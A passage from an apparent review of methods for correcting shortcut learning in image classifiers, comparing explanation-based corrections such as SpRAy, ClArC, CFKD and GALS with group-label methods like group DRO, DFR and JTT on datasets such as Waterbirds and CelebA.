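| Squares, two minority groups | 100%, 81.8% | 100%, 99.8% |
| Squares, one minority group | 100% | 99.2%, 98.4%, 99.8% |
| Smiling, two minority groups | 20.0%, 58.3% | 99.1%, 99.4% |
| Cancer tissue, one minority group | 81.8% | 71.3%, 64.5%, 99.8% |
| Follicles | 76.1%, 63.4% | 87.3%, 96.5% |

The 20% figure means that SpRAy put 30 images in a group that really had 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. For hair colour in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut, Delzer and Bender obtained no usable labels in either version of the dataset. They also failed on the smiling faces when there was one minority group, and on one of the two tissue classes when both had a minority group.

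Even the successful attempts required more knowledge than a user would normally have. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They tried many layers and settings and knew which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat their results.

When SpRAy failed to find the shortcut that Delzer and Bender had planted, it sometimes grouped the heatmaps by another feature. On CelebA, the heatmaps clustered by background colour instead of gender. On the tissue images, they clustered by a black bar that covered part of some pictures and happened to appear in only one class. Both features may have been real shortcuts in these small samples, so the results might still have been useful to someone who wanted to know what the network relied on.

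The next table shows average group accuracy after correction with SpRAy's labels. The figures in brackets are the differences from the same method's results with true labels. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC are the two concept-vector methods.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minority groups | 51.1% | 52.1% (0.0) | 64.2% (+2.9) | 76.1% (−2.5) | 86.8% (+7.2) |
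| Squares, one minority group | 68.1% | 68.8% (−5.1) | 76.8% (−0.3) | 76.2% (−9.0) | 90.4% (−2.0) |
| Smiling, two minority groups | 51.3% | 54.0% (−3.5) | 59.6% (+3.3) | 64.6% (−1.3) | 57.0% (−11.7) |
| Cancer tissue, one minority group | 75.4% | 77.5% (−4.3) | 77.0% (−4.0) | 76.5% (−5.0) | 75.8% (+0.7) |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 76.1% (−6.6) | 73.5% (−5.7) | 78.3% (+1.7) | 68.8% (−11.0) |

With SpRAy's labels, DFR lost 3.9 points on average and group DRO lost less than one. RR-ClArC lost 3.4 points on average, but its results varied much more. It lost more than 11 points on the smiling faces and scored below the uncorrected model on the follicles.

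Wrong labels cannot explain all of this variation. On Squares with two minority groups, SpRAy's labels were nearly identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC did 7.2 points better with SpRAy's labels. The validation sets for all the datasets except the follicles had only two images in each minority group, so the choice among RR-ClArC's many settings depended partly on chance.

The labelling errors also seem to have done more harm in choosing a model than in training it. For the smiling faces, Delzer and Bender examined the 20 versions of RR-ClArC with the best validation scores. One did about as well on the test images as the best model with true labels, even though it was trained with SpRAy's labels. But the mislabelled validation images led them to choose a much worse version. Group DRO and DFR had fewer settings to choose from, so such errors were less likely to result in a bad choice.

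### Images of the shortcut from outside the dataset

A person who already suspects a shortcut can define it with pictures. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, call this Concept Correction. Their main version trains a network in the ordinary way, then infers the groups for Waterbirds as follows:

1. Use an image generator to make 50 pictures of land backgrounds and 50 of water backgrounds, with no birds required.
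2. Pass the pictures through the trained network, and use a linear classifier on their activations to get a concept vector pointing from water to land.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations of every training and validation image.
4. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the similarity scores, and label the images under the higher curve "land" and the rest "water".
5. Combine these labels with the class labels, and run group DRO on the resulting groups.

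RR-ClArC would penalise the network's sensitivity to such a vector, whereas Concept Correction uses the vector only to label images.

The resulting worst-group accuracy was 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, both about one point below group DRO with true labels. GEORGE scored 76.2% and 54.9% on these datasets, but it did better than Concept Correction on coloured digits, where the clusters are easy to find. The inferred labels did not have to be very accurate, since on Waterbirds they averaged 76.3% precision and 83.9% recall.

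The choice of pictures mattered more. When Yang and colleagues asked the generator for generic land and water backgrounds, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 53.1%, below the 62.6% of ordinary training. Asking for the habitats of land and water birds gave 80.1%. Prompts that named the exact backgrounds in the dataset, such as bamboo and broadleaf trees, worked best. The choice made less difference on CelebA, where pictures of a "female person" or a "male person" gave 75.6% and celebrity faces gave 87.9%. The number of pictures mattered less, and even four in total gave better results than GEORGE on both datasets. The method avoids labelling thousands of images, but someone has to know the shortcut well enough to describe it.

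Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, try to remove this requirement. Their system, DISC, starts with a bank of 224 concepts, such as "bed", "forest" and "stripes", and 200 generated pictures of each. It looks for concepts whose influence on the classifier is unstable:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, and cluster the training images of each class by their activations and predictions.
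2. Combine one cluster from each class into an "environment", and repeat this for the remaining clusters.
3. For each environment, compute how its images alone would change the weights of the final layer. Multiply this change by a concept's vector to measure how strongly the environment ties the concept to each class.
4. Assign each concept to the class with which it has the strongest overall tie, and calculate how much that tie varies between environments. This variance is the concept's sensitivity.
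5. Blend pictures of the most sensitive concepts into training images of the other classes, without changing the labels, and continue training. Repeat steps 2 to 5 in every epoch.

Suppose the tie between "bed" and the class "cat" is 0.9 among indoor photographs and 0.1 among outdoor ones, while the tie between the shape of a cat and the class is 0.5 in both. The variance is 0.16 for the bed and zero for the shape, so DISC treats the bed as a shortcut and blends beds into pictures of dogs. DISC would miss the shortcut if every cat in the dataset were on a bed, because the bed's tie to the class would then be as stable as the shape's.

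On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in different surroundings, DISC reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 66.0% for group DRO and 62.1% for ordinary training. On Waterbirds, DISC scored 88.7% and group DRO 90.6%, but Wu and colleagues also upweighted the minority groups there, so their DISC result used group labels too. On a version of the ISIC skin photographs with seven shortcuts, they measured how often a model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one. DISC scored 55.1%, well above the best alternative's 45.5%, but random guessing would score 50%.

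The concept bank does not have to contain the exact shortcut. Rulers in the skin photographs appeared as "stripes". When Wu and colleagues removed "bamboo" and "forest" from the bank before training on Waterbirds, DISC used "canopy", "ground" and "plant" instead, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

### What reaches the model

Except in DISC, the correction uses little of the explanation beyond how it sorts the images. Clarify reduces a phrase to one yes-or-no value per image, ExMap reduces a heatmap to a cluster number, and Concept Correction reduces a vector to a label. The phrases "forest" and "trees" therefore lead to the same training objective if they split the images the same way, and so does "red" if it produces the same split. RR-ClArC penalises a direction in the activations, but it computes that direction from the labels, so SpRAy's heatmaps affect the direction only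 through the labels.

If group membership is what matters, inferred groups should work about as well as labelled ones, and the evidence largely supports this. On Waterbirds, JTT scored 86.9% when Chakraborty and colleagues gave it ExMap's groups and 86.7% with true validation labels. Yang and colleagues used their inferred labels in another group method, which compares pairs of images, and came within 2.5 points of the results with true labels on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA. On the standard datasets, where true labels exist, these systems come close to the results with those labels but rarely beat them by more than a point. Their advantage is finding groups that nobody has labelled, such as sliding doors on cars.

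DISC is a partial exception, because it blends its pictures of beds and forests into the training images. Wu and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing the blending with weights that favoured images unlikely to contain the sensitive concepts, and this version did worse than the full method. Reweighting can only change how much each existing photograph counts in training, whereas blending can put a bed behind a dog even if the dataset has few such pictures.

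## What an explanation can tell a model that a group label cannot

A small artificial example shows when reducing an explanation to group labels loses something useful.

### A worked example

Suppose a class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature c is normally distributed with mean y and variance 1. The shortcut a is also +1 or −1, and it equals y in 98% of the training examples. Within each class, c and a are independent.

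The best classifier for these data adds up the evidence from the two features as log odds. The core feature contributes 2c, and the shortcut contributes a × ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.89a. The classifier therefore predicts the sign of

2c + 3.89a

When y = +1 and the shortcut is right, the classifier errs only if c falls below −1.95. That is almost three standard deviations below the mean of c, so the classifier is right 99.8% of the time. If the shortcut is wrong for such an example, c must exceed 1.95 to outweigh it, which happens only 17% of the time.

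Someone with group labels could give all four groups equal weight. The shortcut a would then equal y half the time, so its log odds would be zero and the best rule would be the sign of c. Someone without group labels could instead prevent the model from using a, and the best rule would again be the sign of c. This rule is right 84.1% of the time in every group, so overall accuracy on data like the training data falls from 98.2% to 84.1%. With plenty of examples in each group, the two kinds of information lead to the same classifier, and having both adds nothing.

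But if a equals y in every training example, two groups are empty, so balancing is undefined, and the group label repeats the class label. The rule that best fits the training data uses a alone, and it is wrong whenever a differs from y. A model forbidden from using a still learns to predict from the sign of c, with 84.1% accuracy.

But the prohibition has to be accurate. Features in a network rarely have a coordinate each, so a method such as RR-ClArC forbids a direction. If that direction tilts 20 degrees from a towards c, the model can use only what is perpendicular to it, and its rule becomes the sign of

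0.94c − 0.34a

This rule treats the shortcut as evidence against the class it usually accompanies, and the former majority becomes the worst group.

| Rule | Accuracy when the shortcut is right | Accuracy when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for the training data | 99.8% | 17.2% |
| Shortcut alone | 100% | 0% |
| Groups balanced, or a forbidden | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Forbidden direction 5° off, towards c | 81.9% | 86.2% |
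| Forbidden direction 20° off, towards c | 73.8% | 91.4% |
| Forbidden direction 20° off, away from c | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| Forbidden direction 45° off, towards c | 50.0% | 97.7% |

The last row shows the result a concept vector would give at 100% correlation. The vector between the averages of examples with and without the shortcut points exactly along a if all the examples belong to one class. At 100% correlation, no class contains both kinds, so the examples have to be compared across classes. The class averages differ by 2 in c and by 2 in a, which tilts the vector 45 degrees away from a. Concept vectors therefore need minority examples, just as group methods do. Bender and colleagues report no results at 100% correlation for RR-ClArC or last-layer retraining (DFR) because neither can be applied there. A mask doesn't have this limitation, since a person can mark the background of an image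 without comparing it to another image.

### Waterbirds without minority images

The training set for the version of Waterbirds with 100% correlation contains only 3,694 landbirds on land and 1,101 waterbirds on water. The test set is unchanged. Uncorrected networks score between 21% and 46% in the worst group, depending on the paper.

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, replaced hand-drawn masks with a phrase. Their method, GALS, asks CLIP, the pretrained model that matches images to text, which parts of each image fit "a photo of a bird". This gives a map A with values from 0 to 1, and the training loss is

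classification loss + λ × the average size of [gradient of the output with respect to the pixels × (1 − A)]

GALS is close to the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, but with a soft mask that requires no human labour. It raised worst-group accuracy from 34.3% to 56.7%, while upweighting the rarer class gave 34.8%.

In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) used bounding boxes, which are quicker to draw than exact outlines. Their best loss rewards the model for the share of its positive relevance that falls inside the box. It does not require that relevance to be evenly spread, so the background inside a box does little harm. With boxes on a random 1% of the training images, or about 48 birds, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.1%.

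Both methods beat their baselines by a wide margin but still misclassify more than two in five images in the worst group. One reason is that the penalty only partly moved the model's attention. Petryk and colleagues checked their models with a different saliency technique and found that the most important point lay on the bird in 59.3% of images, up from 46.5%. Even these scores may be slightly high, because the researchers chose the settings for GALS on a validation set with an even split of backgrounds.

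*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name of the wider category that both classes belong to, such as "bird", to settle whether the labels refer to birds or backgrounds. The method, SupER, divides the network's features into two parts, each with its own classifier. Training pushes the first classifier's heatmap towards CLIP's map of the bird and the second's towards the rest of the image. Only the first classifier makes predictions after training.

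The table gives worst-group accuracies from the comparison. The last row is a rough upper bound because it comes from a network trained and tested on birds with the background removed.

| Method | 95% correlation | 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| JTT | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| GALS | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |
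| Ordinary training, birds only | 85.6% | 83.0% |

At 95% correlation, the group methods and JTT beat SupER, and a description of what matters adds nothing. DFR also scores above the ceiling, which Liu, Liu and colleagues think may be a sign that methods have become overfitted to this benchmark. When the correlation rises to 100%, the group methods and JTT lose 25 to 42 points, while SupER loses fewer than five. Group DRO still beats ordinary training by ten points, but that gain can't come from information about backgrounds, because its group labels are identical to the class labels.

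Another approach is to use masks to build the missing images. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, do this in four steps:

1. Lay a 16-by-16 grid over 287 images and mark the squares that contain the bird.
2. Train a small network on these grids to find the bird in every training image.
3. Cut out each bird and fill the hole in the background with an image generator.
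4. Train the classifier on birds pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

The comparison includes an older method by Chang and colleagues, which uses an exact mask for every image and trains on versions of the images with parts filled in.

| Method | Worst group, with minority images | Worst group, without minority images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
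| AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | about 93% | 92.2% |

Here the group methods do worse than ordinary training once the minority images are gone, but in the previous table they did better. Without those images, the methods' effect seems to depend on training details that have little to do with the shortcut.

The loss barely affects background swapping because the method makes its own minority images. It needs no shortcut labels to do this, since drawing backgrounds at random from the whole training set still gave 91.7%. The quality of the filling also mattered little, as simple substitutes such as the image's average colour lowered the score by only about two points.

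*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) reports 86.3% at 100% correlation, using a small set of image pairs that the model should treat the same way. If a pair shows the same bird on two backgrounds, it also includes a minority image. So on this dataset, masks and similar feedback seem to help most when they supply the examples that group methods lack, and less when they only penalise the model's explanation.

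### Shortcuts that overlap the core feature

Masks work unusually well when the shortcut is the background, because the shortcut and the core feature occupy different pixels. Petryk and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to such cases, and give the example of a model that uses race as a shortcut to estimate age from a face. No mask can cover a person's race and leave the signs of age visible. Group labels avoid this problem because they only record which group each person belongs to.

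In the ovarian follicles that Bender and colleagues study, the shortcut is size. The class depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but more developed follicles are also usually bigger. A mask could not remove one feature without the other, because both belong to the same object. Group DRO, which uses group labels, raised average group accuracy from 65.9% to 79.2%, while counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), in which a teacher judges edited images, reached 83.9%. Only explanation feedback about location has difficulty with such shortcuts. An edited image can show a follicle that has changed only in size, and a concept vector can represent a colour cast across the whole picture.

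Edits also have limits, since identifying a shortcut is of little use if nobody can change it without changing the class. Alavi's system looks for shortcuts in the model's mistakes, changes them in the training images with a text-guided image editor, and retrains on the results. Other models check that each edit has left the class intact. On CelebA, the system correctly identified gender as the shortcut for blond hair, but worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training, 87.6% for group DRO and 89.9% for DFR. In one of three runs, the checks rejected the direct edit of gender and kept an edit of beards and an irrelevant one. In the other two, no edit passed. The system retrained only the last layer in this experiment, on 20,000 photographs, which may also have lowered its accuracy.

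Two features can also be separate in the image but mixed inside the network, which is the real counterpart of the tilted direction. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tested this on the standard Waterbirds data, which include minority images. They kept a pretrained ResNet-50 fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its 2,048 features, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%.

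They then compared masks and group labels as ways to remove the background. With masks, they scored each feature by how much more it depended on the bird's pixels than on the background's, and kept the 100 highest-scoring ones. This raised worst-group accuracy to 67.7%. With group labels, they trained a linear transformation to sort the information into one part for the class, one for the background and one for everything else. A classifier on the class part reached 78.7%.

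Combining masks with group labels gave 81.0%, but keeping only the 20 directions of greatest variation in the class part gave 81.7% without any masks. Both scores are close to the 82.9% that the same kind of classifier reached when trained on evenly split images. So when the groups were known and none was empty, an unsupervised step worked as well as masks. In another pretrained network, DINOv2, choosing features by mask made the results worse, apparently because few of its features respond only to birds or only to backgrounds. The study used masks only to select features, so it leaves open whether they would help more if used to train the whole network.

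### Several shortcuts at once

Each additional yes-or-no shortcut doubles the number of groups, so two classes and five shortcuts make 2 × 2⁵ = 64 groups, some of which will be nearly empty. If each shortcut independently misleads in 5% of images, all five mislead together in one image in 3.2 million. With explanation feedback, five shortcuts need only five prohibitions, and a single mask covers all five if they lie outside the object.

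Alavi tested a case of this kind, in which a model had to tell cats from dogs in 8,000 small photographs. Alavi added four artificial shortcuts, such as a colour tint and a border, each of which matched the class in 95% of images. A training set of this size contains, on average, 0.05 images in which none of the four matches the class. Worst-group accuracy was 0.2% for JTT, 34.4% for group DRO and 43.6% for DFR. Randomising all four shortcuts in the training images gave 70.9%. This is a best case for edits, because Alavi had drawn the shortcuts and could change them perfectly.

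Correcting only some of the shortcuts can make the model depend more on the rest. If the worked example has a second shortcut, b, that equals y in 90% of cases, then b contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to the log odds. The best rule for the training data is then the sign of 2c + 3.89a + 2.20b. The next table shows the effect of forbidding the model to use b.

| Examples | Accuracy with both shortcuts in use | Accuracy with b forbidden |
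|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts right | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Only b wrong | 96.8% | 99.8% |
| Only a wrong | 56.1% | 17.2% |
| Both wrong | 2.0% | 17.2% |

The lowest accuracy has risen from 2% to 17%, but accuracy has fallen sharply on examples where only a is wrong. On those examples, b and the core feature had together outweighed a. Alavi credits Li and colleagues with documenting this pattern in 2023 and naming it the "Whac-A-Mole" effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

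For a linear model of this type, Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls as more shortcuts are removed, although accuracy on individual groups can. Not all of the shortcuts have to be removed. In a simplified version where the core feature is intact in every test example, the model classifies every group correctly once the core feature's weight exceeds the combined weight of the remaining shortcuts.

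Alavi then added a semi-transparent watermark to a version of Waterbirds, as a second shortcut alongside the background. Removing the background's influence lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark's influence lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% in the first case and 85.8% in the second, and it reached 98.2% when Alavi removed both influences. The drop was much larger in a test with eight artificial shortcuts. Removing the influence of four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

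Incomplete group information has the same effect. On UrbanCars, JTT stopped the model from depending on the background but increased its dependence on the nearby object. Chakraborty and colleagues found the same with DFR when they gave it labels for only the background. The Whac-A-Mole effect is therefore a reason to cover as many shortcuts as possible with either kind of annotation.

Explanation feedback has an advantage when nobody can list the shortcuts, because a person can specify what is relevant without listing what isn't. Petryk and colleagues tested this on photographs of people in which some settings and objects appear more often with one gender than the other. They gave GALS only the phrases "an image of a person" and "a photo of a person". The share of women it classified correctly rose from 66.8% to 74.2%, while the share of men fell from 83.6% to 79.8%. On photographs of five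 kinds of red meat, full of sauces and side dishes, the phrase "a photo of meat" and a close variant raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.2%.

Heo and colleagues report a similar result on six ImageNet classes, using masks in which people had marked a different irrelevant region for each class. Their combined penalty raised a measure of the model's sensitivity to the relevant region, relative to the irrelevant one, from 47.9 to 65.0, while accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.6%.

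Gains like these are hard to interpret because nobody knows which shortcuts the model has stopped using. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts, not that it relies on relevant features instead.

### Does the content of the feedback matter?

A correction can also work for reasons unrelated to what the annotator knows, as weight decay may have done on Decoy MNIST. A direct check is to replace the feedback with nonsense and see whether the benefit disappears.

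In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture, and a common shortcut is to guess from the wording of the question. Several methods had reported large gains from training models to attend to the regions that people consider relevant. In *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) found that random regions gave similar gains. They concluded that the methods had worked as regularisation, by keeping the model from fitting the patterns in the questions too closely, and that a simple penalty without any annotation did nearly as well.

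In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano and colleagues (2021) used experts' masks to train medical-imaging networks to ignore everything outside the relevant region. This often improved accuracy on data that differed from the training data, but the networks whose saliency maps moved closest to the experts' masks did not reliably improve the most.

For CFKD, the corresponding control is a teacher who accepts or rejects edited images at random. On a dataset of squares, feedback from a person, a model trained on unbiased data and ground-truth masks all improved the classifier, while the random teacher reduced it to chance. Bender and colleagues infer that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from the extra images. But besides withholding information, a random teacher adds wrongly labelled images to the training set, so the test supports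 only the weaker claim that bad feedback does harm.

A better control in the same paper adds images from the same type of generator without consulting a teacher. This raised average group accuracy on the squares from 51.1% to 54.9%, while CFKD reached 94.5%. On smiling faces with a watermark, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 63.1%, while CFKD reached 79.6%. Accuracy did not change on the three other datasets. Extra images alone explain some of CFKD's benefit on the faces and very little elsewhere.

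Roder and Schweighofer found that generic changes to the images can be harmful. On Waterbirds without minority images, blending pictures together and shifting their colours lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. Their own method depended on correct information about where the bird was. It tolerated grids that marked too many squares as bird, but its accuracy fell sharply when the grids marked too few, presumably because parts of the bird then counted as background. Ghitu and colleagues found the same asymmetry with masks.

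Errors in feedback do more harm when some shortcuts remain uncorrected. Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the edited images and kept the old label. When only the background's influence was removed, these errors lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. When the watermark's influence was also removed, even 10% of such images lowered accuracy only from 98.2% to 85.9%.

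Choosing the right edits also mattered on these images. Randomly chosen edits reached 76.3%, although the pool included some of these harmful swaps. On a language task, choosing did not help. Alavi had 12 ways to rewrite sentences without changing their meaning. Using all of them equally gave 64.7% on a test designed to expose shortcuts, compared with at most 62.8% from selecting among them and 59.0% from ordinary training. If it is practical to vary every irrelevant feature, it may not be necessary to know which ones the model was using.

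The clearest evidence that an explanation's content matters comes from reversing it. Rao and colleagues trained the same type of network on the 100% correlated birds again, but rewarded it for attending to the region outside the boxes and scored it on recognising the background. For a waterbird on land, the right answer to one task is the wrong answer to the other, so both experiments can be compared by the share of these birds classed as waterbirds. That share was 43.4% without guidance, 56.1% with guidance towards the bird, and 37.2% with guidance towards the background. The images and labels were identical, and boxes on 1% of the images shifted the answers in opposite directions. Smoothing alone could not do that, because its effect would not depend on whether the annotator marked the inside or the outside of the box as relevant.

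## Which annotations each method really uses

"Needs no group labels" usually means only that a method doesn't need them for the training images. The method may still use them to choose its settings, or get equivalent knowledge from another source. The table lists what ten correction methods use.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Held-out balanced data | Prior knowledge of the shortcut | Other feedback |
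|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All images | To choose settings | No | Yes | None |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | No | To refit the last layer and choose settings | Balanced by group | Yes | None |
| JTT | No | To choose settings | No | Yes, to label the validation images | None |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | No | No | Balanced by class | No | None |
| Mask penalties | No | No, in the original version | No | Of the shortcut's location or the core feature's | A mask for some or all images |
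| CRAYON | No | No | No | Only of the core feature | Yes-no answers about saliency maps or neurons |
| P-ClArC | Shortcut labels in at least one class | To choose settings | No | Yes | None |
| RR-ClArC | Shortcut labels in at least one class | To choose settings | No | Yes | None |
| CFKD | No | No | Only to train a model as the teacher | Only of the classes | A teacher's verdict on each edited image |
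| Clarify | No | No, only class labels | No | No, the user infers it from errors | A short phrase |

Some entries vary between papers. Delzer and Bender used validation group labels to choose the settings and training length for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, whereas Dreyer and colleagues trained both for a fixed ten epochs. Mask penalties also vary. Petryk and colleagues tuned theirs on a validation set split evenly between backgrounds.

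The methods also need different kinds of knowledge. Shortcut labels require someone to have identified the shortcut, but CRAYON's annotators only have to recognise the core feature. For a smile classifier, Lee and colleagues showed people the part of the face that the model relied on and asked whether they could tell if the person was smiling, which they could answer without knowing that hair colour was the shortcut.

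Most of CRAYON's benefit seems to come from this knowledge of the core feature. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.3% with both kinds of answer, 67.4% with only the maps that people had judged relevant, and 46.6% with only the irrelevant ones. This comparison somewhat favours the relevant maps, because their loss had 50 times the weight. Answers about the first network's maps also raised the worst-group accuracy of a different type of network from 66.2% to 76.7%. A "yes" therefore turns a saliency map into a rough mask of the bird that can be used to train other models.

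CRAYON uses simple judgements, but not necessarily fewer of them than group labelling would need. Two people judged each of the 4,795 training images, giving 9,590 judgements, twice as many as labelling every background once. CRAYON still reached 69.7% with judgements on only 500 images.

### Group labels in the validation set

Liu and colleagues call JTT's group-labelled validation set small. The next table gives the sizes of the standard sets, as counted by LaBonte and colleagues.

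| Dataset | Training examples | Validation examples | Smallest validation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 1,199 | 133 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 19,867 | 182 |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 45,180 | 2,111 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 82,462 | 613 |

The validation set is 12% to 40% of the size of the training set. A label can also involve more than one judgement. In the version of CivilComments that JTT uses, an annotator has to check each comment for eight kinds of identity.

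The Waterbirds validation set contains more minority images than the training set, with 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water, compared with 56 and 184 in training. DFR learns from these validation images, while group DRO uses them only to choose its settings. DFR needs fewer group labels than group DRO on this dataset, but its labels cover more minority images. On CelebA, the training set contains more minority images, with 1,387 blond men compared with 182 in the validation set.

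Labels used only to choose settings can matter just as much. Liu and colleagues expect JTT to do at least as well as ordinary training if the validation set is large enough, because ordinary training is a special case of JTT. This assumes that the validation set can be used to find the best upweighting factor for the worst group. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, JTT did worse than ordinary training on both image datasets.

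Comparisons of methods often leave out these labels. Qiao and colleagues sort methods by whether they use group labels for training, for validation or not at all, and put SELF in the last category. But LaBonte and colleagues, who introduced SELF, say they use group labels to choose its settings, although 1% of the usual number is enough. Lee and colleagues similarly list JTT among the methods without human annotations.

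Class-balanced last-layer retraining uses no group labels, although it benefits from the even split of backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set. In another test, LaBonte and colleagues removed this advantage by holding out 5% of the training set for the refit. Compared with class-balanced training on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17% on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but lowered it on MultiNLI. They could not explain the gains, because both parts of the data were equally unbalanced between groups. Hill and colleagues later found that refitting clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, so the gains may not be reliable.

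Clarify's users do not need group labels either, but they need to see enough errors to notice a pattern. The evenly split Waterbirds validation set contains far more of the cases that reveal one than a random sample of the training data would. Clarify also draws on outside knowledge through CLIP's pretraining on images and text.

### Concept vectors use the same labels

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC count as explanation methods, but they build their concept vectors from shortcut labels, so they use no information about the images that group DRO or DFR couldn't also use. If they perform better with the same labels, the advantage must come from how they use the labels or from differences in training and tuning.

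Delzer and Bender gave all four methods the same true labels. RR-ClArC had a higher average group accuracy than group DRO on eight of the nine datasets. This is evidence for suppressing a direction rather than reweighting groups, at least on their small datasets, but not evidence that explanations supplied information missing from the labels.

However, concept vectors can require fewer labels. On Waterbirds, a vector computed from waterbirds alone would require background labels for 1,113 training images, while group DRO requires them for all 4,795. This advantage disappears if the researcher does not know which class will give the better vector. Delzer and Bender tried both classes and compared the results by average group accuracy on the validation set, which requires labels from all four groups.

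Delzer and Bender also had to decide which value of the shortcut counted as "present". The choice is obvious for a timestamp but arbitrary for the colour cast of two hospitals' images. It affects P-ClArC, which moves every image towards the average image without the shortcut, so they tuned it as another setting. It makes no difference to group DRO, which treats the groups alike.

### The teacher in CFKD's experiments

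Bender and colleagues say that a domain expert can act as the teacher in CFKD without knowing the shortcut or any data science. In most of their experiments, however, the teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on data from which they had removed the artificial correlation. Delzer and Bender also used an oracle, which they trained on data with equal groups.

Human teachers took part in only one test, which used the artificial squares with a correlation of 0.6 instead of the 0.96 in the main comparison. Their feedback helped less than the oracle's. The same test included an automatic teacher that had a mask for each image and compared how much an edit changed the relevant and irrelevant pixels. With that teacher, CFKD uses the same annotation that a mask penalty uses.

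Using an oracle instead of a person makes large experiments possible. Delzer and Bender generated four edited images for each training and validation image, so a dataset of 1,000 images required 4,000 verdicts. The substitution is reasonable when the task is to recognise a smile or blond hair. It is harder to assess for breast-cancer tissue, where Delzer and Bender could not tell whether the edited images were realistic or what their true classes were.

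Bender and colleagues say their comparison put CFKD at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect group labels. But CFKD received feedback from a network that had learned the same task without the shortcut. Anyone who had that network could use it directly instead of correcting the biased one. DFR could have refit the last layer on that network's balanced training data, but in Delzer and Bender's trial it had only a balanced subset of the biased training set, with eight images per group on most datasets.

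Some of CFKD's gains probably come from this outside knowledge and not from correcting the planted shortcut. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD improved classifiers even when the training data contained no planted correlation, and they suggest that the teacher had passed on knowledge about other, unknown shortcuts. RR-ClArC improved classifiers about as much on this data without a teacher, but only after extensive tuning. Improvements on data with a planted shortcut can therefore include gains unrelated to that shortcut.

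### What a fair comparison would hold equal

All methods should start with the same labelled examples, but the way those examples are divided should suit each method. Delzer and Bender instead gave every method the same trained network and the same images. DFR therefore refitted the network on images already used to train it, and they acknowledge that this probably made DFR less effective. They also applied group DRO to the finished network, although group DRO normally trains a network from the start. The network's loss on the training images was often close to zero already, which left little for group DRO to reduce.

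LaBonte and colleagues make a better comparison because both of their methods use the same total amount of data. Their baseline trains on the training and held-out data combined, while last-layer retraining reserves the held-out data for refitting the last layer.

If one method has a teacher or masks, the others should have access to the same knowledge in a form they can use. For CFKD, this would mean giving DFR the oracle's balanced data, or replacing the oracle with people. Lee and colleagues' comparison instead favored the mask penalties, which used ground-truth maps, while CRAYON used answers from ordinary participants. CRAYON's lead over them is therefore more impressive than it would be with equal annotations. But neither group DRO nor DFR was among the 12 rival methods, so the comparison does not show whether yes-no answers are better than group labels used in training.

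Methods being compared should also use the same validation data, with the same access to group labels. If researchers tune one method by worst-group accuracy, they should tune ordinary training that way too. Idrissi and colleagues found that this greatly improved ordinary training. The images used to choose settings also have to be separate from those used for fitting. Qiao and colleagues found that their reweighting method, GSR, overfitted on CelebA when they used the same images to guide its weights and select the final model, so they split the validation set in half.

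Tuning effort is the hardest condition to equalise, because the methods have different numbers of settings. In Delzer and Bender's trial:

- DFR used one standard configuration.
- Group DRO had five values of weight decay.
- P-ClArC had up to 13 layers, two classes, two types of vector and three ways of summarising the activations, or 156 combinations.
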